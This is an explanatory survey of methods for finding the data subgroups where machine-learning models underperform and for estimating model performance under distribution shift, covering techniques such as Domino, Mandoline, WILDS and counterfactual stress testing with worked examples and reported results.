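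The Slice Finder paper tested its search on known weaknesses, created by picking slices at random and flipping each label in them with 50% probability. Slice Finder recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree did, and much more accurately than ordinary clustering. A decision tree divides the data into parts that can't overlap, so it misses overlapping slices. On the census data, it also produced groups as small as five people.

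### Domino: searching images

A photograph has no columns to combine. Domino, the algorithm of Eyuboglu and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Embed. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do images and the phrases that describe them.
2. Slice. A mixture model assumes that every case belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical region of embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions.
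3. Describe. Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, so that a group of cars isn't simply described as "car". It then picks the best-matching phrase from a list of thousands.

The second step chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. At γ = 0 this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ pulls together cases on which the classifier made the same kind of error.

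Few datasets record where models fail, so Eyuboglu and colleagues constructed 1,235 test problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created each weak slice by making a subclass rare, by correlating the label with something irrelevant, or by mislabeling some of the subclass's examples. In some problems they also simulated the classifier's predictions, because a trained classifier may have other weak slices, and an algorithm that found one of those would wrongly count as a failure.

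Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its first-choice phrase named the slice correctly in 35%. On slices created by a correlation, a trivial baseline that sorted cases by their true and predicted labels and ignored the images' content did better. This probably works because when a model relies on a shortcut, most of its errors of one kind occur where the shortcut fails.

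Those results date from 2022, and newer methods do better. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran several algorithms on the same benchmark and measured what share of the ten top-ranked cases belonged to the planted slice. Their own method averaged 61.1% for rare subclasses and 47.4% for correlations, compared with 52.5% and 36.2% for Domino.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

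A developer who runs such an algorithm gets a set of images and has to interpret them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this. They trained an image model on COCO, a public collection of everyday photos, and chose five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). They then assembled 60 groups of photos, 12 for each object: four from Domino, four from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photos in which the model had missed the object.

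Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photos, without knowing which method had produced each group. For every group, they described where they thought the model failed and marked the photos that fitted their description. The study collected 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To check each hypothesis, the researchers then ranked photos of the object by similarity to the student's description and kept up to 40 that matched it. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 points lower than on photos of the object in general. The researchers found the required minimum of 15 matching photos for 136 hypotheses.

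| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photos matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Photos matched the description significantly more often in both algorithms' groups than in the random ones, but only Domino's groups led to significantly more correct hypotheses. Some individual verdicts must also be wrong, because a 95% interval around an accuracy of 50% extends 25 points either side with 15 photos, and 15 points even with 40.

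Earlier researchers had often judged these algorithms by coherence, meaning whether a single description fitted most of a group. In this study, the number of photos that fitted a description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' groups. All three students gave the same description for a quarter of the groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

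### Why a found slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms' own objective is to blame. An algorithm that looks for high error can gather the mistakes within a concept and leave out the successes. Suppose a model detects 70% of all trains, and also 70% of the 200 trains photographed at night:

| Night photos of trains | Cases | Detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the found slice | 50 | 5 | 10% |
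| Not in the found slice | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The model is no worse at night than at other times, but it missed nearly all of these 50 photos, which show trains at night. The group is perfectly coherent, and every photo in it belongs to the concept. A company that looked only at this group could wrongly conclude that the model is weak at night and collect thousands of new night photos unnecessarily.

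This can't happen in the same way with Slice Finder, because a slice such as "education = doctorate" includes everyone with a doctorate, whether or not the model was right about them. Its slices can still look weak by chance, since the search picks the worst of many candidates.

A sound check therefore uses cases that played no part in the search, and membership in the slice is determined without using the model's predictions. New data alone is not enough, because a grouping rule that uses those predictions, as Domino's mixture model does, can group errors together again when applied to new photos.

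### Testing a description on the whole slice

Finding every case in a large dataset that fits a description used to require paying people to read the whole dataset. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses language models instead. A user of its tool, SemSlicer, enters a criterion such as "Muslim" to find the comments about Muslims. In the best fully automatic setup, a strong model labels eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses them as a guide to label every text in the dataset. Keyword search can miss most of the matching texts. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" picked out only 6% of the reviews that were about location.

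They tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members they knew, in four datasets of comments and reviews. Its labels had an average F1 score of 72%. (F1 is high only if most of the selected texts belong to the slice and most of the slice's texts are selected.) These imperfect slices still showed where a model was weak. Seven of the true slices had significantly low accuracy, and so did SemSlicer's versions of all seven.

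Labelling mistakes mostly add ordinary cases to a slice, which shrinks the gap, though a large gap is still visible. They can also create a gap. For comments about gay people, the model's accuracy was not significantly low on the true slice (70.6%) but was on SemSlicer's version (63.8%). Yang and colleagues also used the ordinary 5% significance threshold for all 26 tests, so some of the seven weaknesses may be due to chance.

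Labelling 6,000 comments for one criterion took 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators, so a developer can afford to revise a hypothesis. One researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender, saw that many of the results merely contained words like "she", and realised they were actually interested in power imbalances.

*GH-ESD* (2025) also starts from a hypothesis, but scores how strongly each case fits it instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It then checks whether the error rate rises with the score. This check includes correctly handled cases as well as mistakes, which guards against the problem with the night trains.

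Subgroups found by an algorithm can also help explain a confirmed weakness. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) examined an unexplained difference in how well models detect collapsed lungs in men and women. The groups their algorithm found with the best and worst performance differed in how many patients had chest drains, which suggested that the model was treating a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so this shortcut would cause more false alarms in men.

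They then compared the sexes on a test set in which drains were equally common in both. The difference, which had been highly significant (p < 0.001), was no longer significant (p > 0.1). That is much stronger evidence than the groups alone, although a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no difference. The same search suggested that another model used heart-monitor cables to detect a partly collapsed lung. They didn't run a balanced test for the cables, so that explanation is still a hypothesis.

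### Measuring coherence without labels

Domino's benchmark can only reward an algorithm for finding slices that somebody has already labelled. Yu and colleagues propose a measure of coherence that needs no such labels. They connect each case to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and count the connections inside a group:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over pairs of cases in S,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is among the nearest neighbours of case i, and 0 otherwise. A scattered group has few internal connections and a tight one has many. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the measure rose whenever they narrowed a group, for example from blond people to blond men. The variance of the embeddings, a more obvious measure, sometimes moved the wrong way.

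Their algorithm gives each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢLᵢ + λ · ΣΣ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where Lᵢ is the model's loss on case i, λ sets how much coherence counts, and a cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. Because it needs only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification.

This makes the groups easier to recognise, but the first term still rewards the algorithm for choosing errors and leaving out successes. Johnson and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect that a tighter group will make a hypothesis about the whole concept more accurate.

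*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for small, uniform slices over complete ones. A complete slice of blond men, for instance, could hide separate problems with young men and men with rosy cheeks. This is a good reason to look at small groups when deciding what to repair, but not to skip the complete slice when claiming that a model is bad at something. A narrower concept such as "young blond men" can also be tested in full.

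### A tree for clinical risk models

In August 2026 Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, applied tree-based search to models that predict a patient's risk. They look for groups in which the predictions are too high or too low on average, as measured by

δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z],

where Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, ŝ is the predicted risk and Z stands for the patient's characteristics. Because treatment changes who dies, they replace Y with an estimate of what would have happened under a single reference treatment. The "unfairness tree" then grows as follows:

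1. Sort the patients by one characteristic, such as age. Going from youngest to oldest, add up the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted risk. If the predictions are right at every age, the two shares rise together. Record the largest gap between them, and do the same for every other characteristic.
2. Shuffle the outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times, keeping each outcome with its prediction, to see how large a gap chance produces.
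3. Split the patients on the characteristic with the smallest p-value, at the point where the gap is most pronounced. Stop if no characteristic is significant after a correction for their number.
4. Repeat within each part, up to five levels deep.

In simulations with 1,000 patients and accurate predictions, the tree made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It identified the responsible variables about 92% of the time when the predictions were badly wrong for some groups, but only 6% of the time when they were slightly wrong. With a sample of this size, a tree without splits is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are accurate for every group.

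Neher and Wolfson tried the method on 30,510 heart-attack patients from a trial in the early 1990s. They used 20% of the data to train six risk models, 60% to grow the trees and the last 20% to check the results. For one model, the tree separated out a group of 5,013 patients who died more often than predicted. These patients were outside the United States, had slow relief after treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Across all the groups, estimates from the last 20% correlated strongly with the original ones, and leaving out groups of fewer than 50 patients made the agreement more stable.

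Anyone can assign a new patient to one of these groups from the patient's characteristics alone, so the check covers whole groups and new patients. But a strong correlation across groups doesn't confirm the result for any single group. Neher and Wolfson call the estimates exploratory because no confidence intervals yet account for the search that produced the estimates.

### Finding the weaknesses of language models

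With language models, the aim is usually to name an ability the model lacks. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to describe the ability each benchmark question requires. They cluster these descriptions, split each cluster into smaller ones to form a tree, and have a language model name every branch. The program then tests, from the top down, whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a weak branch only if all its larger sub-branches are also weak, and otherwise keeps going down. This prevents it from reporting "algebra" as a weakness when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry.

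The tests don't correct for the number of branches, so the results need outside validation, which Zeng and colleagues did in three ways. First, they found weaknesses on one part of a benchmark, had a language model pick out every question in the other part that required the named ability, and measured accuracy on those questions. Accuracy was lower for the weaknesses EvalTree named than for those named by two rival methods. Second, they simulated results for a model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree recovered them better than its rivals did. Finally, they trained a real model on new questions aimed at its reported weaknesses. This raised its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics questions did.

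On Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a branch about sensitive communication. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The low ranking therefore reflected the voters' preferences rather than a weakness in the model.

Any search for weak subgroups is limited by the concepts available to it. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct features. The method can detect gaps only for concepts that the autoencoder represents. Slice Finder is similarly limited by the columns in its data, and Domino by its embeddings.

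Another way to validate a weakness is to check whether it also appears in other models or whether training can repair it. *Beyond Static Rules* (2026) searches for weaknesses in models that translate questions into database queries. Attacks developed on one model also worked on others, and training on patterns found in Gemma-3 repaired weaknesses in Qwen2.5-Coder. This is good evidence that the patterns aren't specific to one model.

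*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system in which AI agents look for patterns in a model's failures, state a hypothesis, specify its test in advance and then try repairs. The system keeps a repair only if it beats the unchanged model on held-out cases. For a small model that reads charts, one of nine candidate signals remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The resulting repair, which had the model transcribe the chart and then zoom in, raised held-out accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%. It fixed 45 cases and broke 6, but a successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis behind it was right.

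A repair raised the same model's accuracy on a set of audio questions from 43.0% to 60.2%, although the tests had supported none of the system's explanations for the failures. Liu and colleagues therefore report the improvement without claiming to know its cause.

Even the supported diagnoses rest on weaker evidence than the repairs. The system tested its hypotheses on the same cases that had suggested them, because the held-out data contained too few examples of each failure. Fixing a test in advance prevents later adjustments, but it doesn't correct for patterns that may have stood out in those cases by chance. Liu and colleagues have also not yet compared their system with a direct search for repairs on the same budget, so it is still unknown how much the diagnoses contribute to the improvements.

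## How is a model tested on data unlike its training data?

Slice scores come from labelled data that an evaluator already has. To learn how a model will do at another hospital, or next year, the evaluator needs either a test that imitates the new conditions or a way to estimate the new score from the old data. Which of these works depends on what has changed.

### Kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be how often the input x occurs with the correct label y in the old data, and Q(x, y) the same for the new data. P(x, y) equals P(x)·P(y | x), the frequency of the input times the chance of the label given that input. It also equals P(y)·P(x | y). Researchers name shifts after the factor that changes:

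- In a covariate shift, the inputs change but P(y | x) does not. A traffic camera that starts running at night takes more dark pictures, but a bicycle in a dark picture is still a bicycle.
- In a label shift, the label frequencies change but P(x | y) does not. During an epidemic more chest X-rays show pneumonia, though pneumonia looks the same as before.
- In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. If the data leave out education, and people in Maryland are better educated than people in West Virginia, two people with identical records can have different chances of employment in the two states.

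These categories overlap, because a label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 30% chance of having pneumonia. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, that chance rises to 77%. This change can be predicted from the new label frequencies, unlike a change caused by an unrecorded variable.

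*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) sorts shifts by whether the test groups appeared in the training data. In "subpopulation shift", the same groups appear in new proportions. In "domain generalization", the test groups were absent from training, such as patients at a new hospital. The two often occur together. For instance, satellite images from years after those in the training data may also show familiar regions in new proportions.

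### Damaged images and matched pairs

The easiest way to make a shifted test set is to alter data that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The original labels still apply because these changes don't alter which object a photograph shows.

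Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at strength s. The average of CE over the 15 corruptions is the model's overall score, and lower is better.

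In these now-dated results, ResNet-50, a later network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%. Its average corruption error was only 23.3% lower than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each model's clean error to measure how much error the corruption added. By that measure, the later networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

They ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not necessarily perform well on another, so a good score after such training would be little evidence of how well the model handles corruptions it has not seen.

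A more controlled test uses matched pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one respect and should get the same answer. In ImageNet-P, a companion dataset, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. They counted how often the model's answer changed between frames. This needs no labels, but it measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that gives every frame the same wrong label gets a perfect score.

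### New photographs and new sites

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for *ObjectNet* because pictures from the web tend to show objects in typical places and poses, which lets a model use the background as a clue. They paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. It showed the pose with an animated box rather than a sample picture, so that people would not look for, say, a particular style of chair.

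The team discarded about 48% of the 95,824 photographs, many because people who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. They kept 50,000 photographs, covering 313 classes. On the 113 classes that also exist in ImageNet, six models published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

Researchers dispute how much of this drop is due to the unusual poses and rooms. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the models were built to recognise single objects but were given whole, cluttered scenes containing several. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and many of the backgrounds as uncluttered, but they accept that some views are hard for people too. A new dataset changes many things at once, so the size of a drop is easier to establish than its cause. Every ObjectNet photograph comes with its assigned room,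 angle and rotation, so evaluators can at least compare scores across these conditions.

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, tests models on distribution shifts that arise in real applications. Several of its ten datasets test models on data from sources not used in training. One has 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital whose images were not used in training. Another has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, with different cameras for training and testing. When the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions, the benchmark usually reports performance on the group where the model does worst. One satellite-image model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

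WILDS can't show how often distribution shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out other shifts they tried, such as driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users, because performance hardly changed. A low score at a new site also doesn't prove that the shift caused it, since the cases there may be harder for any model. Training a second model on data from that site and testing it there would help separate the two explanations.

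### Rewritten problems for language models

Language models are trained on so much text that evaluators often can't tell which problems a model has already seen. One response is to rewrite known problems so that memorised answers no longer work. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. These results are for 2024 models and don't carry over to current ones.

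Having 50 versions matters because a model's score on any one renumbered test could easily be a few points lower by chance. On 100 questions, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 3 points. With many versions, an evaluator can see whether the model's score on the published test is unusually high compared with its scores on the others, as it would be if the model had memorised some of the answers.

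New numbers can also make a problem harder, for instance by requiring longer arithmetic, in which case a lower score isn't evidence of memorisation. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, addressed part of this by making two separate edits to each of a set of difficult mathematics problems. One edit kept the original method valid, and the other required a different method. Models did much worse after the second edit, and some of their mistakes came from applying the familiar method where it no longer worked. But problems that need a new method may also be harder for someone who has never seen the originals, so it's unclear how much of the drop memorisation explains.

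### Calculating the new score from old data

Sometimes an evaluator can estimate the new score without labelling any new data. The expected loss on the new data is

Σ Q(x, y)·ℓ(x, y) = Σ P(x, y)·[Q(x, y)/P(x, y)]·ℓ(x, y),

where ℓ is the model's loss on a case and the sums run over all possible cases. The right-hand side is an average over the old data in which each case has the weight Q(x, y)/P(x, y), called the density ratio. In a covariate shift P(y | x) is the same in both and cancels, which leaves w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The evaluator can estimate this ratio from inputs alone, so the new data need no labels.

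Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on images taken by day and 70% on images taken at night, and the test set is 90% day and 10% night. Its score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. To estimate its score at a new site with equal numbers of each, we weight each day image in the test set by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The reweighted score is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

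Reweighting makes the estimate less certain. If the test set has 1,000 images, half of the estimate now depends on only 100 night images, and the standard error rises from 0.8 points to 2.3.

Like the earlier correction for slice proportions, reweighting can't account for inputs that never occur in the old data or for a change in P(y | x). Nobody can directly estimate how often a particular photograph occurs, so researchers usually train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities. But the classifier may rely on any difference between the two sets. If all the new images carry a timestamp and almost none of the old ones do, the few old images with timestamps get very large weights, even if timestamps don't affect the model's accuracy.

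### Mandoline

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, avoid this by reweighting on slices and ignoring everything else about the input:

1. The user writes slicing functions, short rules that put each case in or out of a slice, such as "the image is blurry" or "the sentence contains 'not'".
2. The program applies them to the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data.
3. Using half of the old data, it finds weights that make the mix of slices match the new data as closely as possible. The user can also enter how often each rule is wrong and which rules are correlated.
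4. It computes the weighted score on the other half.

In one test, the model classified portraits as male or female. It was 97.5% accurate on sharp images and 91% accurate on blurry ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% on the old data, where 1% of images were blurry, to 95.6% on the new data, where 30% were. With "blurry" as the only slice, Mandoline's estimate of the new accuracy was off by 0.16 points on average. The average error was 0.53 points using weights from a classifier trained on image features, and 1.74 points using the unadjusted old score.

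Weighting by slices isn't always more accurate than weighting by features. On online comments with a changed mix of identity groups, the feature-based weights were off by 0.03 points and Mandoline, which uses slices, was off by 0.12.

Mandoline's estimates go wrong when the user leaves out a slice that matters. Chen and colleagues show this with models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the original dataset, when the second sentence used only words from the first, it failed to follow in only 1.7% of pairs. The new data came from HANS, a stress test in which the second sentence always uses only words from the first but does not follow in half of the pairs. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the original dataset to make reweighting possible.

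| Slices in use | Average error of the estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| Shared words | 16.9 |
| + a rough rule for pairs where the second sentence does not follow | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + the model's own uncertainty | 5.9 |
| + the output of feature-based weighting | 0.6 |

With the first slice alone, the weights favour old pairs with shared words, and in most of those the second sentence follows from the first. The new data contain many pairs where it doesn't, and the weights don't account for them. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error in which only one part shrinks as the sample grows, while the part due to missing slices stays. They could see the estimate improve as they added slices because they knew the true scores, but a user without labels for the new data couldn't check this.

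### The worst mix of cases

An evaluator who doesn't know what the new mix will be can ask how bad it could get. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every group that makes up at least a share α of the data. The groups are defined by attributes Z that the evaluator chooses, such as age and region. If μ(Z) is the expected loss of cases with attributes Z, the worst-case loss is

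W_α = the largest average of μ(Z) over any group with a share of at least α.

There are infinitely many such groups, but the worst one consists of the cases with the highest μ(Z), taken until they make up a share α. W_α is the average of μ(Z) over these cases. In the day and night example, the worst 10% consists of all the night images and has an error rate of 30%. The worst 20% is half night and half day images and has an error rate of 17.5%, and the worst 50% has an error rate of 10%.

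The same result can be used in reverse to certify the model for groups above a certain size. If the user can accept an error rate of 10%, the model is good enough for every group that makes up at least half of the data, but this guarantee fails for any lower minimum size.

If Z identifies every case together with its label, the worst 5% of cases for a model with 95% accuracy are just its mistakes, and the test is useless. Li and colleagues therefore use the expected loss given Z, which can't be observed. They fit a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from Z, then use it on the rest to pick out the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss. Averaging the predictions would carry over the second model's errors, so they add a correction that in effect replaces the predicted losses with the actual ones. If the second model ranks cases badly, it picks a group that isn't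 the worst, and the result looks too good.

Li and colleagues tested dosing models on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between people. Earlier researchers had found that a simple linear model predicted the dose as well on average as more complex ones. Li and colleagues found that it also did about as well on the 5% of patients with the worst predictions, but every model's loss on those patients was up to six times its average. A doctor could therefore use the linear model instead of a more complex one, though none of them was reliable for every patient.

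In a second experiment, four models that classify land use from satellite images had accuracies of 59% to 61% on images taken up to 2013. A network trained with a penalty for robustness had the lowest average loss, while a model based on CLIP, the network that Domino uses, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, with 56% against 51% to 53% for the others, and 38% against 31% to 33% in Africa. This is encouraging for choosing models by worst-case loss, but it is one comparison of four models, and CLIP had also been trained on far more data.

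The worst case accounts for every possible change in the mix of existing cases, but not for new kinds of cases. It can also be too pessimistic, because the worst 5% may be scattered cases that no real site would ever see together.

### What caused the drop?

When a model does worse at a new site, the remedy depends on the kind of shift. Cai and colleagues show how to split the drop, given enough labelled new data to evaluate the model but not enough to train another. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the expected loss on input x under the old and new relation between inputs and labels. These are comparable only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so they define a shared distribution S, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the old and new inputs. It is high where both are high. The rise in loss is then exactly the sum of three terms:

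- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from more frequent hard cases of a familiar kind
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], from a changed relation between inputs and labels
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from cases that were rare or absent in the old data

To estimate the middle values, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new and adjust its probabilities for the sizes of the two samples. They weight each old case by the probability that it is new and each new case by the probability that it is old, so the cases that the classifier can't identify as old or new count the most.

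Suppose the new site in the day and night example has equal numbers of day and night images, and its error rate at night is 40% instead of 30%. The overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 22.5%. The three terms are 2.6, 2.1 and 10.3 points, so the method attributes 2.1 of the 15 points to the changed relation. This figure depends on the choice of S. The extra errors at night would add 1 point if measured on the old mix of images and 5 points if measured on the new one. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable definitions of S led to similar conclusions in their experiments, but the terms are a better guide to the likely remedy than to the exact size of each effect.

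A method for explaining why a model's accuracy drops on new data was tested on census data with constructed shifts, so the cause of each drop was known. A model that predicted employment without education data had an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had 66% accuracy on the general population, and the method correctly identified unfamiliar cases as the cause. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included all ages but over-represented young people, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

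They also used it to explain why a popular remedy had failed on satellite images. The remedy trains a network to represent old and new images similarly. This reduced the loss due to changed inputs, as intended, but the same representation now went with different labels in the two periods. The loss due to the changed relation between inputs and labels grew, and the model did no better overall.

Each of these terms is an average over everyone, so a large decline in one group can go unnoticed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that checks whether each kind of shift causes a large decline in any subgroup, and then looks for the variables responsible. The user chooses in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth reporting.

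### Do artificial shifts predict real ones?

Tests on artificially corrupted images are useful only if their results predict something about performance under real conditions, and Koh and colleagues doubt that they generally do. They cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. They also cite a case in which training with artificial blur that closely resembled real blur improved performance on real blurry images.

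In May 2026, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether more realistic artificial images better predict the effects of real changes, in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generative model on medical images labelled with the type of scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. To create a counterfactual image, the model encodes a real image, changes one attribute and decodes it again. If the changed attribute is the scanner, the result should show the same patient as another scanner would have recorded them.

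The team trained classifiers on images from one type of scanner or one sex, using three network designs and three seeds for each. The chest X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia, and the mammogram classifiers graded breast density. The team then measured how each classifier's score changed on counterfactual images, real images from the other group, and images with a simple change such as more contrast or blur. The real images were matched to the original test set by label, and X-rays also by age, so that a different mix of patients would not distort the comparison.

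The table shows the gap between the change in score on the artificial images and the change on the real ones, in points of average precision for X-rays and AUC for mammograms. Both measure how well a classifier ranks cases. Of the simple image changes, each row includes only the one that happened to do best, which favours the simple tests.

| New test group | Best simple change | Counterfactual images |
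|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips scanner | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| X-rays, IDC scanner | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| X-rays, male patients | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| X-rays, female patients | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Counterfactual images also gave the closest estimates in all four tests that changed scanner and sex together. For scanner changes in X-rays, the estimates were correct in every case about whether the score would rise or fall, including for the IDC scanner, on which performance improved. For mammograms, the direction was correct 96% of the time, but the estimated drop was too small, especially on the Senograph 2000D.

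Stammel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the predicted and real changes for X-ray scanners, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. However, scores fell on one scanner and rose on the other, so a method that only got both directions right would have a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the results, was 0.49. The real test groups also had few positive cases. The Philips group had 6,179 images but only 121 with pneumonia, and the smallest group in the combined tests had 54.

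The generative model was trained on images from the target scanners, but not on their diagnoses or on images of the test patients. The method can therefore save a hospital from labelling cases from a new scanner, but it can't simulate a scanner that nobody has used. It also assumes that the edit preserves the signs of disease, which radiologists have not yet checked.

### When the data pipeline breaks too

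Even real new data can be misleading if their source has changed in more than one way. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. A fall in recorded listening can have two causes that look the same in the model's inputs. Users may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match users with their listening records (a failed join) and entered zeros, in which case users are as likely to stay as before.

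Leest and colleagues simulated both and compared reweighting with optimal transport as ways to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar old one and assumes that only the recorded values have changed, not the outcome. The table gives the average error over 30 trials.

| What changed | Old score left as it was | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
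|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when behaviour had changed, but it was worse than keeping the old score when records had failed to match. In the second case, it gave extra weight to old users with no activity, who really were likely to leave, to represent new users who only appeared inactive. When both problems occurred together, neither method did as well as keeping the old score, possibly because the two changes moved the score in opposite directions.

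Their own method treats the two sources separately:

1. Use the software's logs to find out which step of the pipeline changed, for example from a flag that records whether each match succeeded.
2. Reproduce the fault in the labelled old data, by blanking the same share of records or restoring an equally outdated copy.
3. Reweight the old data to match the new, using only values that the fault did not affect.
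4. Run the model on the altered records and compute the weighted score.

They tested it on twelve public datasets with known population differences and on three that run over time, and added six types of faults. With missing values in the twelve datasets, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for the unadjusted score. On the streaming data, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, respectively. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for a model of loan defaults with missing values, the unadjusted F1 score was slightly closer to the truth.

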